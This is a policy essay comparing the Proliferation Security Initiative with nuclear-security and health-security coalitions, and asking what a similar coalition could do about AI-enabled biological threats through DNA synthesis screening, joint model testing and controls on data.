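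The GICNT's joint leadership attracted countries that the PSI could not. Russia brought in China as a founding partner, and India and Pakistan had joined by 2009, although all three have stayed out of the PSI. Joining was also easier because the GICNT was directed against terrorists, so no government had reason to think it was the target, and because partners did not promise to stop one another's ships.

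The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism grew from 13 partners in 2006 to 75 in June 2009 and 82 a year later. Growth then slowed, as it did for the PSI after its early years. NTI's fact sheet *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* (2019) gives a total of 89 partners and calls the group "a rare 21st century example of successful collaboration" between the United States and Russia.

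The partners were slower to begin practical work, taking almost two years to hold an exercise. The National Institute for Public Policy counted this delay among the group's weaknesses and suggested that the group lacked an equivalent of the PSI's Operational Experts Group to push it into action. In June 2008 Kazakhstan and eight other states rehearsed the response to a terrorist seizure of a nuclear facility near Almaty. Two years later the partners activated an Implementation and Assessment Group, with Spain as its first coordinator, which set up working groups on detecting nuclear material and tracing its origin. In 2011 the partners added a third priority, responding to attacks.

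The exercises then became more specialised. In 2013 Spain and Morocco practised responding to simultaneous attacks with devices that scatter radioactive material. In 2015 the Netherlands staged a mock trial to help national laboratories prepare expert testimony about smuggled nuclear material. The mock trial was a sensible use of a network of specialists, because a prosecution can fail even after police intercept such material if scientists cannot explain the evidence in court.

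By June 2009 the partners had held more than 30 activities, or about ten a year. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on the Contributions of the Global Initiative* (2016) puts the total at nearly 80 by 2016, which is about seven a year since 2009. Having two powerful governments in charge did not prevent a decline similar to the one in the frequency of PSI exercises.

The GICNT's results are even harder to judge than the PSI's. It ran workshops and exercises, not operations, so there are no seizures to count. The study found only the first edition of the group's plan of work in public, released by Russia's mission in Vienna. It still judged the group a success because it had grown quickly, included a wide range of countries and fitted in with existing institutions, but those measures don't show whether terrorists found it harder to obtain nuclear material.

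### What Russia's invasion of Ukraine did to it

American and Russian officials kept the GICNT going through two earlier crises. After Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, the two governments stopped their joint diplomacy on civil nuclear energy, but the GICNT held its next plenary meeting in The Hague the following June. In March 2014, the month Russia annexed Crimea, both countries signed a joint statement on the group's work. The partners chose them as co-chairs again in June 2015. PSI participants kept Russia out of similar meetings in the same two years. As late as June 2019, Putin sent the GICNT a message of support, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2019).

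The arrangement ended in 2022. The GICNT announced on its website that it was "pausing all official meetings" of the group and its working groups "until further notice". NTI's *Multilateral Drivers of Progress* attributes the suspension to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Holgate (2025) says in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that the United States and Russia could not maintain their joint leadership.

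The feature that had brought China into the group therefore also made the group easy to stop. About 90 governments stopped meeting because two of them could no longer run the group together. The PSI had no such leadership role. When Italy withdrew Russia's invitation in 2022, the other participants met as planned, and the annual exercises continued.

The United States and other partners eventually replaced the GICNT with a Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. Romania and the United States organised a meeting in Bucharest in November 2024 that drew more than 200 people from 63 countries, according to *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)* (Laili, 2025). The GICNT's 2008 plenary drew 56 partners, so interest had evidently survived the break. Morocco and the United States organised the second plenary in Rabat (The North Africa Post,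 *Rabat Hosts 2nd Plenary Meeting of Global Forum*). The United States now shares the work with a different partner each time, which is closer to PSI practice and protects the forum from a quarrel with any one co-host. But the forum would probably struggle if the United States lost interest.

### Groups that faded without a quarrel

Other informal groups on nuclear security declined for less dramatic reasons. Between 2010 and 2016, more than 50 heads of government met at four Nuclear Security Summits. After the last one, senior officials created a Nuclear Security Contact Group to carry on the work without their leaders. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase 2026) says the group struggled to keep senior officials involved and went dormant during the pandemic.

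The summits also produced 11 joint statements, known as "gift baskets", in which groups of willing countries promised to act on particular problems. Most are now inactive. Neakrase identifies three that still produce results. Belgium and the United States lead one on insider threats, Britain leads one on transport security, and Norway leads one on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. Each has a government that organises its meetings, which may have kept it active, although governments may simply have kept working on the subjects they cared about most.

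Neakrase still recommends such coalitions, because formal meetings that require consensus have done worse. At the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security conference in 2024, governments failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration. More than 70 countries then supported a separate statement by the conference's co-presidents, and groups of at least 25 endorsed two new joint statements. But the older gift baskets suggest that many such statements will be forgotten within a decade unless a government takes charge of them.

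### The proposal for biology, 2009

The National Institute for Public Policy considered biology one of the most promising fields for the PSI model, though a challenging one. Its study proposed a Global Initiative to Combat Biological Terrorism, which would connect work that health and security officials were doing separately.

Much of that work was already under way. A World Health Organization network of about 140 institutions had helped to investigate and contain outbreaks in some 40 countries. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had stopped trying, at least for the time being, to agree on a verification system. Since 2002 they had discussed more practical matters such as laboratory security, criminal law and disease surveillance. The US Defense Department had spent about $800 million over 12 years on reducing biological threats, all of it in former Soviet states.

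Under the proposal, small groups of states would have put into practice ideas that the convention's parties were only discussing. They could also have planned outbreak exercises with regional WHO offices. Scientists, doctors, police and customs officers would have met as operational experts. Most of this was preparation for an outbreak, which made the plan more like the GICNT than the PSI. The proposal mentioned preventing the spread of pathogens, equipment and expertise, but it did not explain how officials would recognise or stop a suspect shipment, which is much harder in biology than with centrifuge parts.

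Governments do not appear to have created an initiative of that name, but some existing groups took on parts of its intended work. The Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which the G8 countries founded in 2002, at first paid mainly for projects in the former Soviet Union. Holgate reports that it has since shifted its focus to chemical and biological threats. Its participants coordinate funding for practical projects, but the partnership does not carry out interdictions.

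### The Global Health Security Agenda

The Global Health Security Agenda, which the United States and partner governments launched in 2014, is the closest match to the health side of the proposal. According to its *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, it includes nearly 70 countries, along with international organisations, non-governmental groups and companies. It aims to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

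Like the PSI, the Agenda is voluntary, has a wide membership and uses working groups on particular subjects. But its members mostly promise to improve their own laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency services. A health minister can do this without accusing another country, and the improvements are useful even if no terrorist ever attacks. The work is expensive, however, and poorer members need outside money for it, whereas endorsing the PSI costs almost nothing until a partner asks for help with a ship.

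Members of the Agenda have also been more willing to let outsiders judge their progress. Some early participants volunteered for external assessments of their health systems, and the WHO drew on that experience when it designed its own evaluations. The State Department, by contrast, refused to "grade" PSI participants. This suggests that members of a voluntary group will sometimes agree to be graded, at least when it can help them attract funding.

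The Agenda's work on AI has so far consisted mainly of advice. Its biosafety and biosecurity group issued the *APP3 Statement* after the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The group warned that AI could combine with synthetic biology to cause serious harm, urged countries to develop guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and supported creating an international "AI-Bio Forum". It also praised President Biden's executive order on AI and wanted other countries to build on it, but the group could not keep the order in force, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

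### Who is working on AI and biology now

Most of the current international groups in this field consist of experts rather than governments.

| Group | Who takes part | What it does | What governments have promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | More than 25 experts from companies, universities and non-profits | Advises: statements, research and regular reviews of new technology | Nothing |
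| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | An independent foundation that works with industry and public bodies | Acts through others: develops tools and standards for DNA makers | Nothing |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Government bodies, at first from nine countries and the European Union | Acts on measurement: joint tests of AI models | To cooperate on testing |
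| Recommendations of December 2025 | 14 organisations, including American, Chinese and Russian ones | Advises: 20 proposals to governments | Nothing |
| US-China AI dialogue | The two governments | Talks, and a channel for AI incidents | To keep talking |

### Experts first, governments later

The AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI first convened in 2024, is the "AI-Bio Forum" that the health group had supported ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the overlap of AI and biology). NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists 19 members who agreed to be named, including people from Google DeepMind, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the Beijing-based safety group Concordia AI and Tianjin University. One member works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, but nobody on the list represents a foreign ministry or a regulator.

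The forum has two working groups. One deals with biological design tools, which are AI models that help scientists design proteins and other biological parts. The other watches for new capabilities and studies how to test models for dangerous ones. In 2025 more than 35 experts signed a statement calling on governments, companies, scientists and funders to act. The forum's spring 2026 review found that protein design was improving steadily and that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier for people with less training. It concluded that the technology was advancing faster than the rules for it.

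These reviews give governments a shared and fairly current account of the risk. The PSI's founders did not need such reviews, because customs officers and navies could already recognize a missile. In AI and biology, experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, so agreement on that has to come early.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* compares seven existing bodies to consider what kind of organisation the forum should become. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries, has the most authority of the seven. But it takes two years on average to develop a standard, which NTI thought too slow for AI. NTI also doubted that countries would agree to create a new UN body in the current political climate. It recommended that the forum start as an independent organisation and perhaps later work through a "coalition of the willing",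 with support from a growing group of states.

The PSI's founders avoided negotiating through the UN for much the same reason. But they were governments that could already search ships. The forum began with experts, who can propose rules but not enforce them, and governments may never follow. NTI's approach does have an advantage in attracting participants. Chinese specialists have taken part from an early stage, whereas China's government has never accepted the invitation to join the PSI.

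Secrecy is also a harder problem for the forum than for the PSI. PSI states mainly need to protect their sources, but in biology the information itself can be dangerous, since a detailed account of how someone could misuse a model might help an attacker. Companies may also treat their safeguards as trade secrets. The forum's members therefore have to agree on what they can safely share before they pool what they know, and this gets harder as more countries and companies join.

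### A foundation with a practical tool

IBBIS, based in Switzerland, comes closer to stopping dangerous DNA orders. NTI describes it as an independent foundation that develops tools, works to strengthen standards, and uses a consortium of technical experts for particular projects. Its best-known tool is the Common Mechanism, free software that helps DNA makers check whether an order matches a dangerous sequence. If it does, the company can question or refuse the order without waiting for a government.

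Screening is the field's closest equivalent to the PSI's practical work, but private companies do it instead of states. IBBIS can make screening cheaper and more consistent, though NTI notes that its reach may be limited because it has no official ties to the UN or similar bodies. IBBIS also cannot require companies to screen, and a customer refused by one supplier can try another. National laws that required screening would remove much of that weakness, so IBBIS needs governments more than its independence might suggest.

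### The recommendations of December 2025

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue on military AI between American, Chinese and other experts. INHR, a group with offices in the United States and Geneva, ran the dialogue with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A working group on biology first met in 2024, and in 2025 it consulted specialists in Geneva, in Shanghai and online.

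Fourteen organisations endorsed the text. Four are American and four are Chinese, counting those that also have a base elsewhere. The endorsers include a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Russia's St Petersburg State University. Some are state institutions, but none can commit its government. The members of the working group took part as individuals, and INHR says that the text does not necessarily reflect all their views.

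Some of the 20 recommendations resemble PSI practice, asking each government to name an official technical contact point for other governments and to share information about threats. INHR also asks each government to develop a national policy framework for the most serious risks. It recommends that governments have rules for screening synthetic DNA that cover its makers, its users and the manufacturers of desktop machines that produce it. It also recommends that they be able to test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities, or oversee others who do, without creating dangerous organisms.

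The text is more cautious about models that anyone can download, recommending that governments "consider" when limits on access to the code, training data or other parts of a dangerous model might be appropriate. This wording probably made it easier for organisations from rival countries to agree, as the word "appropriate" did for governments in the PSI's Statement. But governments that endorsed the Statement were making promises about their own conduct, while the December recommendations are other people's proposals for what governments should promise.

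The number of groups also overstates how many people are involved. Five organisations that endorsed the recommendations also have someone on the AIxBio Global Forum's list: Concordia AI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the United Services Institution of India. This overlap helps the groups avoid contradicting one another, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence of a wide consensus than if they had reached it separately.

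### What governments do themselves

Government institutes for AI safety and security, unlike the expert groups, can test models on behalf of a state. Ten founding members launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In its early joint exercises, the network mainly studied questions of method, such as whether institutes in different countries would get similar results when they tested the same model in several languages.

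Two members went further on biology. The American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, including its biological capabilities, and published the results in late 2024. As in a PSI operation, the governments with the means and the willingness acted together without waiting for the rest. But Anthropic had given them access voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to block the release.

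After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two countries planned another exchange by November. An incident channel could help if an AI system helped someone cause an outbreak, because each government would know whom to call. But it does not oblige either government to test models, screen DNA orders or restrict anything.

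In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, an opinion piece written before that announcement, Goldsmith argues that the two countries share an interest in going further. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and an engineered disease would spread across borders. He proposes common standards for screening dangerous biological work and says the United States should not rule out exchanging intelligence with China.

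The United States and China have a common interest, but the PSI's record gives reason to doubt that they would share intelligence. PSI participants, many of them allies, kept some of their operations secret even from one another. American and Chinese officials would have to share warnings about biological threats while each suspected the other of using the information for its own programmes. Cooperation on screening standards looks easier, since both governments could publish them without revealing a source.

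If officials take up biology in the new dialogue, they can start from the December recommendations, which institutions in both countries have already endorsed. Naming a technical contact point would be one of the easiest to carry out. Common screening rules would take longer, since each government would have to apply them to its own companies.

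## What a PSI-style coalition could and could not stop in AI-enabled biology

An AI-enabled biological threat is deliberate biological harm that AI makes easier or worse. A chatbot might explain laboratory work to someone who has never done any, or a biological design tool might help a trained scientist make a pathogen more dangerous than its natural form. The groups working on this now mostly advise governments, set standards or test models. A coalition modelled on the PSI could also try to stop shipments, but only where an attacker still needs something that a government can find and hold.

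### How much AI helps an attacker

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help untrained people do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a scientist would build a virus from a known genetic sequence.

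Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on smaller measures. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent grew cells successfully, against 55 percent of the internet group. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

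The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, the stages a PSI-style coalition would try to obstruct.

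Developers have since released much stronger models, so it matters why the older ones helped so little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual skills better than text does. But SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models could fix that fairly quickly, though people would still need practice to develop manual skill.

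For newer models, the public depends heavily on what developers report about their own products. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This finding is more worrying than the trial's, but it concerns people who already have money and skills, using a model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. We cannot infer from it how a novice would do with Mythos 5 in a real laboratory.

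Design tools have also improved. In August 2026 researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria rather than people, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The same article describes an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 helped test more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. Skilled teams with good equipment ran both experiments, and neither tested whether an attacker could make a weapon.

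*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a discussion among 14 senior officials and experts at the Munich Security Conference. The organisers gave them a fictional scenario in which a well-funded extremist group with trained virologists used AI design tools to cause a pandemic. The participants found this plausible, but their agreement is weak evidence of how likely it is. Some argued that an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical experience, however good the AI became.

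On this evidence, a coalition should probably worry more about small groups with some training and money than about lone amateurs. Such groups are also more likely to buy from commercial suppliers, and governments can look for those purchases.

### Five conditions for an interdiction

The PSI's cases suggest that an interdiction needs five things: an object within some state's jurisdiction, intelligence that identifies it, an authority willing to act, enough time, and an inspection that can tell illicit cargo from legitimate cargo. The BBC China case met all five. Officials found the missiles on the So San but would not keep them. The intelligence about the Yinhe was wrong.

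Several of these conditions are harder to meet in biology. The Strategist's *Counterproliferation in the age of AI* (2023) points out that the tools of modern biology are much smaller than the cargoes navies used to look for, and that buyers can order many of them online. The table applies the five conditions to six things an attacker might want.

| What the attacker wants | Jurisdiction | Intelligence | Authority | Time | Inspection |
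|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Supplier, parcel and buyer are each in some country | The supplier sees the sequence and the customer | The supplier can refuse; customs may hold a parcel | Usually days | Software finds known dangers but cannot judge intent |
| Laboratory equipment | The seller's country, ports and airports | Sellers and export-control officials see single purchases | Export-control and customs officials | Days or weeks | Poor, because most equipment has ordinary uses |
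| Work by a contract laboratory | The laboratory's country | Staff see the work they are doing | The laboratory, or a regulator with power over it | As long as the project lasts | Fairly good if staff understand the project's purpose |
| Sensitive biological data | The data holder's country, until release | The data holder knows the contents and the users | The data holder or its funder | Only before someone copies the data | Officials can classify the data but not a user's intent |
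| A hosted AI model | The country of the company or its servers | The company can see requests | The company can refuse or close an account | Seconds for an answer, longer for a project | Uncertain, because honest scientists ask similar questions |
| Downloadable model weights | The developer's country before release, many countries afterwards | Developers can test the model but cannot follow every copy | The developer, or a government with power over release | Only before release | Tests can measure ability but not a future user's intent |

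Synthetic DNA is the closest match to a PSI cargo. It usually travels from one national territory to another, so governments rarely need the flag-state consent required for ships on the high seas. But a legitimate laboratory may have good reason to order a sequence that looks dangerous. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Its staff would have to check about 1,000 flagged orders to find at most one attacker. The inspectors who opened the BBC China's containers had an easier task, because few honest customers need parts for gas centrifuges.

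A customs officer has less information than the supplier. American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols to identify it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Engineered genetic material looks like any other sample to an untrained eye. Some legitimate researchers, according to the same article, break transit rules to avoid delays, so a false label is weak evidence of an attack. It could still give customs officers a legal reason to hold a parcel, as undeclared cargo did for the Indian officials who searched the Ku Wol San.

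Contract laboratories, which do research or manufacturing for clients, see much more of a project than customs officers do, but getting information from them is difficult, partly for political reasons. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) describes American drug companies' deep reliance on Chinese contractors. A Western government that suspected a client might have to ask a Chinese company to reveal that client's trade secrets, and the company would have to consider what Beijing thought of the request.

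A company that hosts an AI model already has the information and the power to act. A coalition could warn the company about a suspicious user or ask it to preserve records, but no foreign official could intervene before the model answered a question.

### One DNA order in three countries

In a hypothetical case, a start-up orders a piece of DNA from a supplier abroad, to be shipped through an air-freight hub in a third country. The supplier's software flags the order because the sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen. Only the supplier knows about the flag and the buyer's name, address and payment details. It can refuse the order without asking anyone, in which case there will be no parcel to intercept.

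The supplier asks for an explanation, and the start-up says it is doing vaccine research. This could be true, but the fictional extremists in the Munich exercise also posed as a biotechnology start-up. The supplier cannot search police or intelligence files, and it may lose an honest customer by refusing. If the law does not require a report, the supplier might decide on its own without any government learning of the order.

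In this case the supplier accepts the explanation on Tuesday and ships the DNA, but also tells its national police about the order. The police have no records on the foreign start-up. The buyer's government could check whether the company has a real laboratory, but the police do not know whether to call its health ministry, its export-control office or its police. Privacy law may also forbid them to share the customer's details with that government. These problems take two days to solve.

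On Thursday an official in the buyer's country discovers that the start-up's address is a rented mailbox. He can warn the other two governments, but ordering the DNA may not have been a crime, so he may have no grounds to search the founders' homes.

The parcel has meanwhile reached the hub. Customs officers there can see only a label and a small tube. They may hold the parcel if their law covers biological goods in transit and someone sends them the tracking number and a sufficient reason. Laboratory testing may take longer than the law allows customs to hold the parcel. If the officers release it, the buyer's government has one more chance to stop it on arrival.

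A PSI-style coalition would help most when a suspicious parcel is already in transit and countries have only a day or two to stop it. Each country could name a contact point that answers at any hour, and the participants could agree beforehand what a request should contain and how quickly to reply. Belize accepted two-hour deadlines in its boarding agreement with the United States because a ship would keep moving while officials decided. An air parcel moves faster than a ship, which leaves less time to respond.

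The coalition could not create the missing legal powers. The law has to require the supplier to report, allow the police to share the customer's details, and authorize customs officers to hold the parcel. National parliaments would have to enact most of this, whereas the PSI's founders could begin with powers they already had.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

Synthesis screening means checking both an order for DNA or RNA and the person who placed it. In the United States it began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it from software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s to voluntary federal guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace those rules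 within 90 days, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

The replacement came 15 months after that deadline, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order above a short minimum length, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

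The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

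The policy's main weakness is that it binds only people who take federal money. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has other funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

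Biosecurity specialists gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA qualified praise, according to a Science article cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped that companies would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one of many tools and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

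Congress could close the funding gap. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits and adversarial tests. The House of Representatives also has a bipartisan bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

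The European Union and Britain are developing their own screening policies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) discusses these, along with New Zealand's, as parallel initiatives to the American one. It argues that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad even without an agreement, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. If the European Union and Britain set similar conditions, a supplier that refused to screen would lose many more customers.

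China has no mandatory national screening system, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a commentary published before the new American policy. Parts of China's Biosecurity Law could support one. BGI and GenScript, two large suppliers with Chinese links, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers. The commentary describes customer checks as the hardest part of screening and says China may have an advantage there because it already verifies the identity of most of its population.

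ChinaTalk says that companies with about 80 percent of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Both can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA, and some smaller ones may screen without saying so. The capacity figure measures how much ordinary trade the checks cover, but an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

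### What a coalition could do besides seizure

Specialists disagree about whether the field needs another international body. Severance and colleagues found that governments need an official forum to assess AI-related biological risks together, although the Munich participants had little interest in entirely new regimes. In GMF's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, Hanfling and Tewell argue that existing institutions should work together better and bring technical experts into diplomacy. A coalition without a secretariat could satisfy both sides if it connected existing offices. The PSI's record suggests four jobs for it, none of which requires seizures.

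A PSI-style coalition could share alerts. Hindustan Times describes a useful precedent from October 2025, when researchers published a study of a flaw in DNA-screening software. They had already told the companies concerned, which distributed fixes before the study appeared. A coalition could help such warnings reach smaller suppliers and countries outside the usual networks. It would have to limit the technical details to people who could repair the software, since a full description might help an attacker.

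Alerts about customers need stricter rules. A false warning could prevent an honest laboratory from buying materials anywhere, and its owner might never learn why. Participants could require a named official to approve each warning, give it an expiry date, and let the customer contest it unless doing so would endanger an investigation. The American policy will soon give federal authorities regular reports on flagged orders. It will matter more to a coalition whether those authorities may share the reports abroad than how many states sign a statement.

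Joint exercises could test the whole process from flagged order to customs hold. The Munich exercise brought senior people together to discuss policy, but a PSI-style exercise would need a supplier's screening staff, police, customs officers and laboratory scientists, much as Deep Sabre II brought together navies and civilian agencies. Organisers could place harmless test orders, with the governments' consent, and measure how many the suppliers caught and how long it took to reach the right foreign official.

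Such tests would measure success better than the PSI's seizure totals do, because the organisers would know how many orders they had placed. If suppliers caught 60 out of 100 one year and 85 the next, the system would probably have improved, provided the orders were equally hard to spot.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) have already proposed targets of this kind for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. By 2030, they want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from learning which companies might let an order through, so a coalition could publish the overall result and give each supplier its own score privately. PSI governments could not cite the need to protect sources as a reason to withhold the overall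 result.

Model laws would address the points where the invented order stalled. They could require suppliers to screen and report orders, let customs hold a suspect parcel for a fixed number of days, and let officials share customer details with a named foreign office. They should also compensate honest buyers, which the PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles does not provide for. NTI's advice to Congress includes some of the technical provisions, such as covering resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers, and having officials review the rules every two years. A coalition could write such provisions into a text that smaller countries could adopt without drafting their own.

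Common tests of AI models would help governments decide which models deserve attention. The network of AI safety institutes already does some joint testing, but the 2026 trial indicates that written tests may overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. Governments could repeat that trial with current models. If four countries each recruited 150 people and followed the same protocol, the combined 600 participants would give them a much better chance of detecting a real effect. They could also publish sooner. The results of the 2025 trial appeared six months after it ended, when the models it tested were already becoming outdated.

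Tests are useful only if someone can act on the results. The Munich participants rated managed access as the most promising safeguard for biological design tools. The developer checks who its users are and asks them for more evidence as a tool becomes more dangerous. The participants had less confidence in software that screens a tool's output, and one said current versions "aren't very good". A coalition could agree on which test results should lead a developer to restrict access, but in most countries it would depend on the developer to comply.

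### Companies that hold the information

A fair objection is that a coalition of states is the wrong kind of group, because companies receive the DNA orders and run the AI models. Governments would often learn of a threat only if a company told them, and a company may hesitate to share a customer's details with its own government, let alone a hundred others.

The PSI has relied on companies before. The German owner of the BBC China reportedly diverted the ship at officials' request. A coalition for biology would need such cooperation much more often, so it would need a legal basis as well as goodwill. Many of the companies seem willing to accept one. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June in which leaders of American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress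 to make screening compulsory.

Their motives are partly commercial. NTI notes that responsible DNA suppliers have had to compete with companies that skip the checks, so a universal rule would protect them from cheaper rivals. The proposed duty falls mainly on businesses other than AI companies, so AI companies' support is better evidence that screening is practical than that they would accept equally strict rules for their own models. Suppliers should still take part in the coalition's working groups, where they could explain what makes a request useful, while governments kept control of police powers and intelligence.

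### Files that nobody can recall

The objection about copied files is much harder to answer. A ship that turns back takes its cargo with it, but anyone who downloads a dataset or a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) can copy them, and the original owner cannot get every copy back. Police could seize one computer without reducing anyone else's access. Users can also modify a downloaded model or remove its safeguards, so the developer's promises about responsible use mean little after release.

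Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose acting before the data become public. They divide biological data into five levels by how much the data might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of data fall in the lowest level and would have no restrictions. The highest level covers information on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms. Approved scientists could work on the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system and take out only checked results.

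Some evidence supports the approach of Bloomfield and colleagues. When developers left data on certain viruses out of the training of two biological models, both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary and acknowledge that future models might learn the same things from less sensitive data. Their plan covers new data, so it would do little about data that is already public. They would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, when scientists need to share information quickly.

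American legislators introduced bills in September 2026 that would direct a federal cybersecurity agency to protect genetic data systems, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. That could prevent the theft of stored data, but it would not govern which results scientists publish.

A coalition could help governments adopt the same data levels, so that a dataset restricted in one country was not openly available in another. It could also encourage developers to test powerful biological models before releasing their weights. After release, it would have to look for the physical steps still needed to carry out a design. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument for China, where developers release many open models, and describes DNA screening as a way to catch a dangerous design after the model's own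 safeguards have failed. Screening would not remove the model from circulation, and it would work less well if attackers could obtain biological material in other ways.

### Producers that stay outside

China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so a coalition without it would have a large gap. China has refused to endorse the PSI for more than two decades. It would probably also refuse to join a coalition that named Chinese companies as targets or asked Beijing to accept American intelligence.

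ChinaTalk suggests an easier request, which it calls "demonstrated cooperation": each country takes a step that is in its own interest and gives the other evidence that it has done so. China could require its suppliers to screen orders to help prevent an outbreak on its own territory. Screening would benefit China even if the United States did less, whereas a country that gives up weapons becomes weaker if its rival cheats. Chinese officials could publish their rules and test results without joining a coalition or revealing customers' names.

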